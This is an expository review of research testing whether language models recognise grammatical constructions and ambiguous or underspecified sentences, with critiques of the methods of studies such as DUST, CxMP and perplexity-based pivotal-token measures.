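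In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part causes the other. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed caused the happiness. In "It was so big that it fell over", the size caused the fall. Linguists call this last pattern the causal excess construction. It also allows adjectives like "happy", as in "I was so happy that I cried".

"I was so happy that I was freed" still entails the sentence you get by deleting "so", "I was happy that I was freed". But "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't entail "I was happy that I cried", because in the shorter sentence the crying is the reason for the happiness. A model that relies on word overlap will accept both inferences.

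Zhou and colleagues collected 111 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews. The sentences in each pair share an adjective, but one uses the causal excess construction and the other uses one of the other two constructions. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether each sentence entailed its version without "so". The models were right about 90% of the time for the other two constructions and less than 10% of the time for causal excess.

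This is why the researchers end their title with "for the Wrong Reasons". The two accuracies add up to about 100%, as they would if the models ignored the construction and nearly always said "entailment", so the 90% would be misleading on its own. Zhou and colleagues compare this with the overlap heuristic that McCoy and colleagues had described in BERT. Because all these items have high overlap, a general preference for positive answers, which the researchers found in other parts of the study, would explain the results equally well. Low-overlap items would help separate these explanations. In either case, the models' correct answers didn't depend on the difference between the constructions.

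Further questions gave more favourable results. Zhou and colleagues split each sentence into its two parts and asked whether the first caused the second. The right answer is yes for causal excess and no for sentences like the one about being freed. If a model says yes equally often to both kinds, its two scores add up to 100%. GPT-4 scored 84% on the first kind and 9% on the second, a total of 93%, so there is no sign that it distinguished them. Llama 2 scored 94% and 47%, a total of 141%, so it must have answered the two kinds differently. GPT-4 also did better when it had to choose between the two directions of causation, scoring 55% and 79%. The researchers concluded that all three models represent the direction of causation to some extent, but far from perfectly.

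Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, found a much clearer distinction with a smaller model. They used the fact that causal excess requires "so". One can say "I was very happy that I was freed" but not "It was very big that it fell over". The researchers hid "so" from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, and measured the probability it gave to the word. A cut-off at 0.78 classified 272 of 277 sentences correctly, and any value between 0.6 and 0.9 worked almost as well. These figures reflect corrections to the data, since of 11 sentences that at first seemed misclassified, three had the wrong label and three were invalid.

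This doesn't require a huge amount of training text. In *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025), the same measure separated causal excess from the other constructions with an AUC of 0.935 for a model trained on only 100 million words.

Rozner and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier failure, although they present it as a challenge. RoBERTa distinguishes the constructions when it predicts a word, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked other models to draw an inference. A model can distinguish the constructions without using that distinction to draw inferences. The prompts could also have caused the failure, since they demand abilities beyond knowledge of the construction, as Hu and Levy's results suggest.

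The method was less convincing for separating the sentences about certainty from those about happiness. Rozner and colleagues measured how strongly the words at seven positions influenced one another, which gave 49 numbers per sentence. All 49 together did not separate the two groups, so the researchers selected the five that differed most, and those did. But they selected and tested the five on the same 40 sentences, which can produce an apparent separation even in random data.

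### Constructions that do not exist

A test that confirms a real distinction may also confirm an imaginary one. Dunn and Eida (2025) examined this possibility in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, using 100 sentences for each of five ordinary clause types, including passives and clauses with two objects. Linguists consider all 100 sentences of a type to be instances of the same construction, so any further division within them should be spurious.

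In their first experiment, Dunn and Eida gave GPT-4 an invented name, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", and a sentence that supposedly illustrated it. GPT-4 then had to pick the three other examples of this construction from a set of six sentences. All the sentences were of the same type, so there was no real distinction to find. If GPT-4 had no distinction of its own, Dunn and Eida expected its choices to vary with the invented name and the example. They report that it instead sorted pairs of sentences consistently 90% to 95% of the time. They conclude that GPT-4 had "hallucinated" constructions and that the test would have confirmed them.

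However, they don't report how consistent random choices would have been. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, each containing six sentences from a pool of 100 sentences. Six sentences form 15 pairs, so the prompts contain 1,500 pairs, while the pool allows 4,950 different ones. If each prompt used a new random set, as the description suggests, most of the pairs that appeared did so only once, and a pair sorted only once can't be sorted inconsistently. If the percentages include such pairs, random choices would also score above 90%, and the result is no evidence that GPT-4 makes any stable distinction.

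The second experiment used activations from the open model Pythia 1.4B. Dunn and Eida averaged the activations for each sentence into one list of numbers, then used a clustering algorithm to split the sentences of each clause type into two groups. A simple classifier trained to tell these groups apart reached F-scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 to 0.99. The same kind of classifier scored only 0.79 to 0.93 on the five real clause types. Yet Dunn and Eida saw no grammatical difference between the groups. For example, one group contained "You can change the color of a control" and the other contained "You change the layout by moving the fields".

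The high scores are unsurprising if, as it appears, the clusters and the classifier used the same activations. The clustering algorithm puts each sentence in the group whose average is nearer, which leaves a flat boundary between the groups, and the classifier is designed to find a flat boundary. Similarly, if people were divided into two groups this way by height and weight, a classifier trained on height and weight would recover the groups even if no natural division existed. The experiment therefore demonstrates that a classifier can score highly on a meaningless division, which makes confirmation bias a serious danger. It doesn't establish that Pythia has learned additional constructions.

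A positive result is stronger evidence for a property when the test rarely gives one in the property's absence. Suppose that 95% of real constructions pass a test. If 5% of imaginary ones also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a construction is real by 19. If 95% of imaginary ones pass, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Researchers can estimate this false-positive rate by running the whole procedure on distinctions they know to be meaningless.

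Inference items are partly protected from this problem because their correct answers depend on what the sentences mean, not on groups found in a model's activations. Deleting "so" changes the meaning of one construction but not the other, whereas an imaginary construction implies no such difference. Dunn and Eida accept that earlier work combining identification with inference would have overstated the models' knowledge only in the identification part.

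### Shortcuts that a passed test leaves open

Inference items can still have shortcuts that their designers missed. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) presents a large set of minimal pairs that test whether models understand what nine constructions mean. For example, after "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", a model should give "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa" a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. In a sample of 896 items, the majority judgment of three native speakers matched the intended answer 96.65% of the time.

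GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, while Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. This comparison is weakened by the fact that Oba and Sugawara couldn't read GPT-5's probabilities and had to estimate its preferences from prompts, and that a version of GPT-5 had generated the sentences about constructions. Mid-sized models did very well on some constructions and very badly on others, which the researchers see as a sign that these models rely on heuristics, as BERT did on HANS. When the researchers replaced familiar words with invented ones, the models they tested became considerably less accurate, unlike people, so some of the models' success must have depended on particular words.

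Oba and Sugawara swapped Lisa and Emma so that a model can't pass by always treating Emma as harder to help. They also asked which person is easier to help, so that a model can't pass by always naming the second person first. But a model that always treats the second person as harder to help would pass all these versions, even if it ignored "let alone". Exposing that shortcut takes another contrast, such as "He can't help Lisa, but he can help Emma", where the names are in the same order but Lisa is harder to help.

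## Recognising and interpreting ambiguous sentences

"He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" has one correct interpretation, but an ambiguous sentence has several. "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" can mean that Andrei used the telescope or that the bag contained it. A model that processes this sentence correctly should allow for both readings, but only the first when "through" replaces "with".

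In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) collected pairs of this kind in a dataset called DUST. They used it to test whether models recognise which sentence allows more interpretations, and whether they interpret the two sentences differently.

### What DUST contains

An underspecified sentence leaves open some information that a reader needs to interpret it. Ambiguous sentences are one kind, because they leave open which of several meanings applies. Others have only one meaning but omit something. For example, "Don't spend too much" leaves out what the listener shouldn't spend. DUST's ambiguous sentences remain ambiguous to the end, unlike a garden path sentence, whose later words rule out the reading suggested by its first words.

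DUST has 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each with a more specified counterpart. They belong to three types from a classification by the linguist Markus Egg.

| What the readings share | Underspecified sentence | More specified counterpart | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grammatical structure and word meanings | "Andrei approached Danny; Yevgeni, too" | "Andrei approached Danny; Andrei approached Yevgeni, too" | 53 |
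| Word meanings, but not structure | "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" | "Andrei looked at the green bag through a telescope" | 148 |
| Structure, but not all of the content | "Don't spend too much" | "Don't spend too much cash" | 1,922 |

The underspecified sentence in the first row leaves open whether Yevgeni approached Danny or Andrei approached Yevgeni. Egg's classification has a fourth type, for words such as "fish" that can be a noun or a verb, but the researchers left it out because they couldn't form minimal pairs for it.

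The last row makes up 91% of the dataset. Most of its pairs (1,613) come from wikiHow instructions to which an editor later added missing information. These sentences are underspecified but not ambiguous. Only about a quarter of DUST is ambiguous, so an overall score mostly reflects how well a model detects missing information.

### Right and wrong labels

Comparing the probabilities of the two sentences, as BLiMP does, would not work here. People often write ambiguous sentences, so there is no reason to expect a model to assign them low probability. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in perplexity between sentences in contexts that left them ambiguous and the same sentences in similar contexts that settled the meaning.

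Wildenburg and colleagues instead put both sentences into one prompt and labelled them. For the pair about spending, the correctly labelled prompt is: 'This is an underspecified sentence: "Don't spend too much". This is its more specified counterpart: "Don't spend too much cash".' The incorrectly labelled prompt swaps the two sentences. Three other wordings describe the sentences as ambiguous and unambiguous, or as containing little or a lot of information or detail.

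For each prompt, the researchers multiplied the perplexities of all its tokens, which gives the inverse of the prompt's probability. A model passes if this product is lower for the correctly labelled prompt. The two prompts contain the same sentences and labels, so only their arrangement can make one prompt more probable than the other.

The arrangement also determines which sentence comes first, and a model may favour one order whatever the labels. Wildenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the label "more specified" in first place. Suppose that correct labels raise a prompt's log probability by a, and that starting with the underspecified sentence raises it by b compared with the other order. The correctly labelled prompt then leads by

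a + b when the underspecified label comes first

a − b when it comes second

A model that can't recognise underspecification has a = 0. If its order preference is b = 3, it leads by 3 in one comparison and trails by 3 in the other, so it is right once and wrong once. The same happens for every pair, so the model scores 50% overall even if it has a strong order preference.

A score of 50% doesn't prove that the model can't recognise underspecification. If a = 1 and b = 3, the leads are 4 and −2, which again gives one right and one wrong. Averaging the two leads before deciding whether the model passed would cancel the order preference and give 1, the value of a.

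The researchers first tried the method on an easier task, labelling very positive and very negative sentences as "positive" and "negative". Every model scored at least 65%, and the average was 75%. On DUST, Mistral 7B scored 74%, Llama 2 65%, OPT 55% and GPT-2 53%. These four scores were significantly above chance, but Flan-T5's was not.

Wildenburg and colleagues conclude from the sentiment check that the prompts work and that the lower scores on DUST reflect difficulty with underspecification. But very positive and very negative sentences are easy to tell apart, so models that mislabel a quarter of them are probably making errors because of the format. Mistral's 74% may therefore understate what it can recognise.

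The models did worse when prompted directly for the letter of the more underspecified sentence. Llama 2 was right 48% of the time and OPT 49%. OPT answered "A" for all but 18 of the 2,123 pairs.

### Length, complexity and familiar sentences

Using both orders doesn't rule out shortcuts based on other differences between the sentences, most obviously length. In the 1,613 wikiHow pairs, the more specified sentence is the original with extra words, so a rule that calls the longer sentence "more specified" would get all of them right. These pairs make up 76% of DUST, so the rule would score higher than Mistral even if it got every other pair wrong. It would also suit prompts that describe one sentence as containing "a lot of information".

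Mistral did better on the two smaller types, scoring 85% on the first and 79% on the second. Length doesn't distinguish "with a telescope" from "through a telescope", but many other counterparts in these groups are longer too. One further test is whether the preference arises at the words that resolve the ambiguity. Using this kind of check, Prins and colleagues found that accuracy tends to overstate models' linguistic skill.

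Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that models may use complexity as a stand-in for underspecification. Their example is "Andrei and Danny held the yellow bag and chair", where the chair may or may not be yellow. On sentences like this, OPT and Llama 2 came much closer to Mistral than usual, perhaps because the sentences are hard to parse.

There is little evidence for this explanation, but it can be tested because it predicts that the model will mislabel some pairs. "Andrei left the chair on which lay a green telescope" is more specific than "Andrei left the chair with a green telescope", but harder to parse. A model that relied on complexity would label these two the wrong way round, whereas one that relied on length would label them correctly.

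The researchers also suggest that training data may explain the models' very low scores on ambiguous pronouns. Most of these sentences come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test that the models may have been trained on. The models may therefore assign the original sentences a lower perplexity than the altered versions written for DUST.

However, the original appears in both prompts, so a general advantage for familiar text cancels out. If familiarity helps more in one position than in the other, it creates an order preference, which moves the score towards 50% but not below it. All three models the researchers examined scored only 25% on the one Winograd sentence they list, "Sue beat Sally because she had such a bad start". Familiarity could explain this only if the models associated familiar sentences with the label "more specified".

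Common sense may explain these results better. Grammar allows "she" to refer to either woman, but readers take "she" to mean Sally because a bad start explains losing. A model that reads the sentence this way has some reason to treat it as unambiguous. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard in its own dataset, which counts "The man saw the woman with the dress" as unambiguous because a dress can't be used for seeing. Models that followed this standard would lose points on DUST.

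### Interpreting without being asked

Users rarely ask a language model whether a sentence is underspecified, so Wildenburg and colleagues ran a second experiment that doesn't mention underspecification. It uses only the roughly 240 sentences from LAVA, a collection of ambiguous sentences with pictures or videos that show their different meanings.

Each ambiguous sentence has two continuations, one for each reading. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" can be followed by either "That is, Andrei had a telescope" or "That is, Danny had a telescope", but only the first fits after "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope". The researchers measured the absolute difference between the perplexities of the two continuations. They predicted a small difference after the ambiguous sentence and a larger one after a version with only one reading.

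No model showed a significantly smaller gap after ambiguous sentences, but individual examples varied a great deal. In "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag", either person could have the bag. Adding "while" before "holding" means that Andrei has it. The table shows the gap between the continuations "Andrei had a yellow bag" and "Danny had a yellow bag" for three ways of linking them to the sentence.

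| Link to the continuation | Sentence | OPT | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ambiguous | 20.49 | 2.26 | 48.51 |
| None | With "while" | 13.77 | 2.74 | 32.61 |
| "That is" | Ambiguous | 5.07 | 2.42 | 12.81 |
| "That is" | With "while" | 6.03 | 5.54 | 13.32 |
| "Therefore, it is more likely that" | Ambiguous | 1.47 | 0.68 | 2.91 |
| "Therefore, it is more likely that" | With "while" | 1.34 | 0.23 | 5.84 |

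When the link is "That is", the prediction holds for all three models. Without a link it holds only for Llama 2, and with the longest link it holds only for Mistral. The gaps in perplexity are also hard to compare, because the same ratio of probabilities produces a larger gap when both continuations are improbable.

The abstract concludes that models show "little uncertainty" when they interpret underspecified sentences. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the models also did poorly on the specified sentences. With no link, only the smaller Llama 2 model chose the fitting continuation significantly more often than chance. Accuracy improved with "That is" and was highest with the longest link, where Mistral did best. If a model doesn't interpret the sentence with "while" to mean that Andrei has the bag, there is no reason to expect a larger gap after it. The researchers acknowledge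 in the body of the paper that the models may have misread the ambiguous sentences, the specified ones or both.

They also tested whether simple properties of the sentences predicted when a model chose the fitting continuation. Sentence length, word length, word frequency and the age at which people learn the words did not predict this. Models did better on sentences with more concrete words (p = 0.026), but this is weak evidence because they tested five properties.

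### Default readings

People also prefer some readings of ambiguous sentences over others. For instance, Wildenburg and colleagues mention that readers tend to link an unclear pronoun to the first person named. A model with such a preference would show a gap after an ambiguous sentence for the same reason people would. The researchers reply that these preferences should cancel out because the experiment includes both readings of each sentence.

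The reply would be correct if the researchers had recorded which continuation the model gave a higher probability. Suppose that after the ambiguous sentence, a model gives the Andrei continuation a log probability d higher than the Danny continuation, and that a clarification shifts this difference by s towards the reading it supports. The right continuation's log probability is then higher by s + d after the version that clarifies "Andrei", and by s − d after the version that clarifies "Danny". The average is s, so the model's default preference d cancels out.

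However, the researchers recorded only the size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. In this invented example, every clarification shifts the preference by 3.

| Default preference | Gap after the ambiguous sentence | Gap after the version that supports the default | Gap after the version that rules it out | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
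| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The average gap after the specified versions is the larger of the default preference and the shift. When the default is at least as strong as the shift, as in the last two rows, the average gap is the same after ambiguous and specified sentences. In these rows, the imaginary model reproduces the researchers' finding even though it responds to every clarification. In the last row, it also picks the wrong continuation whenever the clarification goes against its default, so its accuracy on specified sentences is 50%.

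The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the clarifications from one that uses them but has strong defaults. Keeping the sign of each gap would separate the two. A model that uses the clarifications should favour Andrei more after the version in which Andrei has the bag than after the version in which Danny has it, whichever man it favours by default.

### Newer models

DUST's models date from 2019 to 2023, but newer ones still have trouble recognising ambiguity when asked directly. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Each model saw an ambiguous and an unambiguous Chinese sentence and answered "1" or "2" to indicate which was more likely to cause ambiguity. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

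On their own dataset of 2,414 such pairs, accuracy ranged from 51% to 56%. Many models strongly favoured one answer, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% when every pair appears in both orders. On CHAmbi, an older Chinese dataset, nine of the 12 models scored below 50%, and the smallest Gemma model scored 26%.

Mo and colleagues liken the models' performance to random guessing, but the small Gemma model chose the clear sentence over the ambiguous one about three times out of four. Like BERT's scores on HANS, its accuracy is too far below chance to be the result of guessing. This suggests that the model used a wrong rule, perhaps one based on length or topic.

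Letting models reason step by step usually improved their accuracy, but some of their correct answers came with bad explanations. One Chinese sentence can mean either that someone likes Xiaoming or that Xiaoming likes something. Qwen3-32B correctly chose it as the more ambiguous of two sentences, but explained only that it doesn't specify who likes Xiaoming. The explanation left out the reading in which Xiaoming likes something. In another case the model found both readings of a phrase, dismissed one as less natural and called the phrase unambiguous. A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its answer, but these explanations give no sign that it had identified the ambiguity correctly.

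Wu and colleagues tested recognition and interpretation separately, using 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences for which native speakers had listed all plausible meanings. DeepSeek-R1 was the best of the eight large models at recognising ambiguity from a simple prompt, with 66% accuracy. A much smaller classifier trained for the task reached 95%. But it also received each sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical structure, so its success may depend partly on such properties.

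When asked what a sentence meant, DeepSeek-R1 gave on average 40% of the listed meanings, and no model ever gave exactly the listed set. A model that always found one of two meanings would score 50%. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that the sentence was ambiguous raised its score by only half a percentage point, and four of the other seven models did slightly worse with the hint. So the models' main difficulty can't have been failing to notice the ambiguity, at least with these simple prompts. Another model judged whether the answers matched the listed meanings, so the exact figures are less certain.

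Translation gives more favourable results. A translator often has to choose one reading, so a model that allows for both should sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. Mo and colleagues sampled 50 English translations of each Chinese sentence, grouped them by meaning and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of translations in a group. Entropy is 0 if all the translations mean the same and 0.69 if they are split evenly between two meanings. It was higher for ambiguous than for unambiguous sentences in every model and on both datasets.

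One Chinese phrase can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, produced the first meaning 40% of the time and the second 42%. The instruction-trained version always produced the first, while the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B always produced the second. Either instruction-trained model would mislead a user who meant the reading it never produced.

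Most of the variety in the translations was unrelated to ambiguity, though. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, average entropy was 1.61 for ambiguous sentences and 1.31 for unambiguous ones. For the instruction-trained version, the averages were 0.44 and 0.38. The comparison is also less controlled than DUST's, because the unambiguous sentences in Mo and colleagues' dataset are different sentences with a similar form, not clarified versions of the ambiguous ones.

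Whether an input is ambiguous for a model also depends on what the model has learned. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes this point about questions. If a question could concern either of two Jungle Book films, only a model that has learned about both can recognise that it has two answers. Larger models in that study tended to register more of the ambiguity, but size gave no consistent advantage among Mo and colleagues' models, which had to judge ambiguity in a single word.

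### Ambiguity inside the network

Models may hold information about ambiguity that their answers don't reveal. Karamolegkou and colleagues decoded this information from models' activations with about 90% accuracy on a small set of sentences, although the same models did poorly when asked about ambiguity.

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) looked for the layers in which models resolve ambiguity. A network like GPT-2 processes text in a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's activations. The researchers trained small six-layer models from scratch on recipes and children's stories to control which words were ambiguous. They replaced half the occurrences of "structure" and of "marmalade" with an invented word, "structalade", which therefore had two unrelated meanings. They also invented general terms for similar things, such as "papango"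 for mangoes and papayas.

The test compared three sentences:

- "This is another structalade, like the other one"
- "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade"
- "This is another marmalade, like the other one"

If the model uses "marmalade" to interpret "structalade", the second sentence should produce activations closer to the third sentence's than the first sentence does. This happened in the middle layers. The activations for general terms such as "papango" hardly changed when Regneri and colleagues added "mango" or "papaya". They conclude that the models resolve ambiguous words but leave general ones underspecified.

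Another explanation fits both results. The second sentence contains the word "marmalade", which alone could make its activations more like those for the third, even if the model never reinterprets "structalade". Adding "mango" to a sentence about a "papango" would change little, because the two words already have similar activations. The researchers accept that this similarity may hide a shift for the general terms. A useful control would be "This is another structalade, next to the marmalade", which adds the word without indicating what a structalade is.

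The researchers also found that as they added more invented words, one set of weights in the models became more complex, by a measure of entropy. They call this finding preliminary, and it was significant only for the recipes.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, went further and changed the activations. They paired ambiguous sentences with clear ones, such as "John and Anna are married" with "John and Anna are married to each other". They subtracted the average activations for the clear sentences from those for the ambiguous ones to get a direction, a list of numbers that they could add to or subtract from a model's activations. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" when it was asked whether a sentence was ambiguous.

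A direction that only encouraged "Yes" would affect every sentence similarly. The researchers therefore measured selectivity, which is the effect on ambiguous sentences minus the effect on clear ones. If the intervention shifted the preference by 2.0 for ambiguous sentences and by 1.5 for clear ones, selectivity would be 0.5. Selectivity generally peaked in the lower-middle layers, but Nikas and colleagues describe the effect as weak.

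The researchers computed the direction from activations at the end of a prompt that asked whether the sentence was ambiguous, so it may partly reflect the answer the model was about to give. This would fit one of their examples, in which a model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born. It first answered that there was no ambiguity. With the direction added, it called the wording slightly ambiguous and invented a 15th Dalai Lama, born in 1965. The intervention made the model report an ambiguity that the question doesn't have. The researchers caution that they may not have found a representation of ambiguity itself.

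## Measuring which words a preference rests on

Wildenburg and colleagues' labelled prompts show whether a model favours the right labels, but not which words produce that preference. A model may label "Andrei approached the person who had a green chair" as unambiguous because of the words "who had", or because it treats the longer sentence as clearer. Prins and colleagues use similar prompts and measure how much of the difference between the correctly and incorrectly labelled versions arises at the words that resolve the ambiguity. The idea comes from earlier research on explaining image classifiers and other models.

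### Stating the expected behaviour first

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map over the pixels. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who uses AI to diagnose metabolic disorders and sees a heat map that highlights fat in the liver. The map shows only which pixels mattered. The clinician supplies the concept of a fatty liver, and may assume that the model has learned to detect it because it is a known metabolic condition.

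Cinà and colleagues call it a semantic match when a model's explanations agree with a concept that people understand. To test for one, they first write a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A defines the cases covered and B describes how the explanation should look in those cases. For a model that sorts pictures of roads into safe and dangerous, A might be that the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, and B that at least 80% of the total contribution falls inside a box drawn around the crossing. The simplest score is the share of A cases in which B holds.

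This score counts a picture with 79% of the contribution in the box as a failure, the same as one with 5%. Cinà and colleagues therefore also measure how far each explanation is from one that satisfies the hypothesis. If the box has 40% of the contribution in the reference picture and 10% in another, the distance is 0.3. They report the median distance and how well distance separates the cases that satisfy the hypothesis from those that don't.

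In their most convincing experiment, the researchers trained two copies of BERT to answer questions about short texts and built a known shortcut into one of them. That copy was trained only on texts with the answer in the first sentence, while the other was trained on texts with answers spread evenly throughout. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, assigned the first sentence about half of the contribution in many of the cases for the copy with the shortcut, but only about 10% in most cases for the other. The procedure can therefore detect a known shortcut.

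Another experiment shows how hard it is to state the right reason for a judgment. A network learned to decide whether the one red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the other shapes, and it was right 91.5% of the time. The correct answer depends on the sizes of the red, the largest and the smallest shape, but these shapes generally accounted for less than half of the contribution to the network's decision. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations. This is too strong, because even a network that solved the task correctly would have to look at the other shapes to find the largest one.

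These experiments also depend on SHAP describing the model accurately. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that if it doesn't, a semantic match is not reliable evidence about the model. Prins and colleagues, who include Cinà, cite several studies that found attribution methods unstable or misleading. They instead use token perplexities, which can be calculated directly from the model's output probabilities, without estimation. Using perplexity limits the method to models that predict text from left to right. Perplexity is not well defined for models like BERT, according to Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*.

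Attribution is meant to show which parts of the input influenced an output, whereas token perplexity shows where in the text the model's predictions changed. If a model chooses "herself" because of the name "Katherine", a good attribution method should point to the name, but the change in perplexity appears at "herself".

### Choosing the pivotal tokens

Prins and colleagues use the term "pivotal tokens" for the tokens that should account for the difference, and take them from the datasets they use. For the sentences about Katherine, the pivotal tokens are "herself" and "himself". One pair from DUST describes a tree that crashed through a roof in a storm. The ambiguous version ends "Now, I have to get it removed", where "it" could be the tree or the roof. The clear version has several trees and "them", so the pivotal tokens are "tree", "it", "trees" and "them".

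In a February 2026 presentation of the work, Giovanni Cinà said that a model that understands the difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences should have higher perplexity at the pivotal tokens when the labels are wrong. The paper divides this into two hypotheses: the correctly labelled prompt should have lower perplexity overall, and most of the difference, ideally all, should come from the pivotal tokens.

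The second hypothesis assumes that a model can detect the ambiguity at the words that differ between the two sentences. This is doubtful for "Andrei approached the person with a green chair". At "with", the sentence could still continue "with red hair", which would be clear. It becomes ambiguous only at "chair", since either Andrei or the other person could have one. A model that processed the sentence correctly might therefore assign a low probability to "chair", but because both sentences contain that word, the method would penalise the model for this.

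Prins and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not apply where the pivotal tokens are hard to define, for instance when a model must judge whether a whole sentence expresses a stereotype. They also report full stops separately, because these can show whether the model predicted that the sentence would continue.

### Six tokens, step by step

The paper's appendix explains the calculation with two prompts of six tokens each. Prompt 1 contains the tokens A to F in alphabetical order, where B and C form one sentence and E and F form the other. Prompt 2 swaps the two sentences, so E and F now come second and third, and B and C come last. A and D can stand for the labels, which stay in place. The model gives each token a perplexity in each prompt, which produces two lists:

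a₁, b₁, c₁, d₁, e₁, f₁

a₂, e₂, f₂, d₂, b₂, c₂

The researchers then rearrange the second list into the order of the first, so that b₁ lines up with b₂, c₁ with c₂, and so on. They take the absolute difference for each token and add up the results:

total = |a₁ − a₂| + |b₁ − b₂| + |c₁ − c₂| + |d₁ − d₂| + |e₁ − e₂| + |f₁ − f₂|

In the appendix's example, C and F are pivotal. The plain proportion is their part of the total:

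plain proportion = (|c₁ − c₂| + |f₁ − f₂|) / total

It is 1 if only the pivotal tokens change and 0 if they don't change at all. The perplexities in this table are invented, and prompt 1 has the wrong labels.

| Token | Perplexity in prompt 1 (incorrect) | Perplexity in prompt 2 (correct) | Difference | Difference divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.05 |
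| C (pivotal) | 200 | 120 | 80 | 0.80 |
| D | 8 | 10 | −2 | −0.02 |
| E | 30 | 33 | −3 | −0.03 |
| F (pivotal) | 90 | 100 | −10 | −0.10 |

The absolute differences add up to 100, and the plain proportion is (80 + 10)/100 = 0.90. Token A never contributes, because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

The plain proportion counts F in favour of the hypothesis, although F is harder to predict in the correct prompt. It also depends on how many other tokens there are. Prins and colleagues introduced the normalized proportion to deal with both problems. It keeps the sign of each difference, averages over the pivotal tokens and subtracts the median over all tokens:

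normalized proportion = ½ × [(c₁ − c₂)/total + (f₁ − f₂)/total] − median share of all six tokens

With the numbers in the table, the average is (0.80 − 0.10)/2 = 0.35 and the median is −0.01, so the normalized proportion is 0.36. A positive value is supposed to mean that the pivotal tokens support the right choice. It has this meaning only if one subtracts the correct prompt's perplexities from the incorrect prompt's, as the table does.

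Keeping the signs solves the problem of direction, but subtracting the median still leaves the measure dependent on sentence length. Suppose that the perplexity of the pivotal token differs by 50 and that of each of ten other tokens by 5, all in the same direction. The total is 100, so the pivotal token's plain proportion is 0.50, and subtracting the median of 0.05 gives a normalized proportion of 0.45. With 40 other tokens instead of ten, the total is 250 and the two proportions are 0.20 and 0.18. Both have fallen by 60%, although the pivotal token's perplexity still differs by 50.

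### Words that occur twice

The six tokens in the appendix are all different, whereas the sentences of a minimal pair share most of their words. "Katherine" occurs twice in each prompt, once before "herself" and once before "himself". The researchers don't specify in the published description which occurrences they compare, and this choice can affect the result more than the model's grammatical ability does.

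If the comparison keeps each sentence together, as the example suggests, it matches a "Katherine" near the start of one prompt with a "Katherine" near the end of the other. The name is hard to predict at its first mention but easy at its second, because the prompt has just quoted almost the same sentence. If the name has a perplexity of 5,000 at its first mention and 2 at its second, each of the two occurrences adds 4,998 to the total. If each pronoun adds 100, the pronouns account for only 2% of the total, and the plain proportion suggests that the model hardly uses them.

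The two differences for "Katherine" have opposite signs, so they cancel out in a comparison of the whole prompts. They add up only because the method takes absolute values.

Alternatively, the researchers could compare the first "Katherine" in one prompt with the first in the other. The text before it is identical in both, so the difference is zero. The second occurrences also follow nearly the same text. This would be more sensible, and the sizeable contributions Prins and colleagues report for pivotal tokens suggest they did it this way.

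A smaller remaining problem with the pronouns is that swapping the sentences changes both the label in front of "herself" and the position of "herself" in the prompt. When "herself" comes second, it follows a sentence with "himself", so a model that merely predicts that the second sentence will differ from the first will give "herself" a high probability. Prins and colleagues average accuracy over four wordings and both orders of presentation, which limits the influence of position on accuracy but doesn't remove it from an absolute difference.

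### What decides which prompt wins

A model passes an item if the correct prompt has the lower sequence perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal. Both prompts contain the same number of tokens, so the one with the lower total surprisal wins. The incorrect prompt's lead in total surprisal is

Σ [surprisal in the incorrect prompt − surprisal in the correct prompt]

where the sum runs over all tokens. If the result is positive, the model has made the right choice, and each term shows exactly how much one token contributed to it. Surprisal is the logarithm of perplexity, so a token's contribution depends on the ratio of its two perplexities and not on the difference between them.

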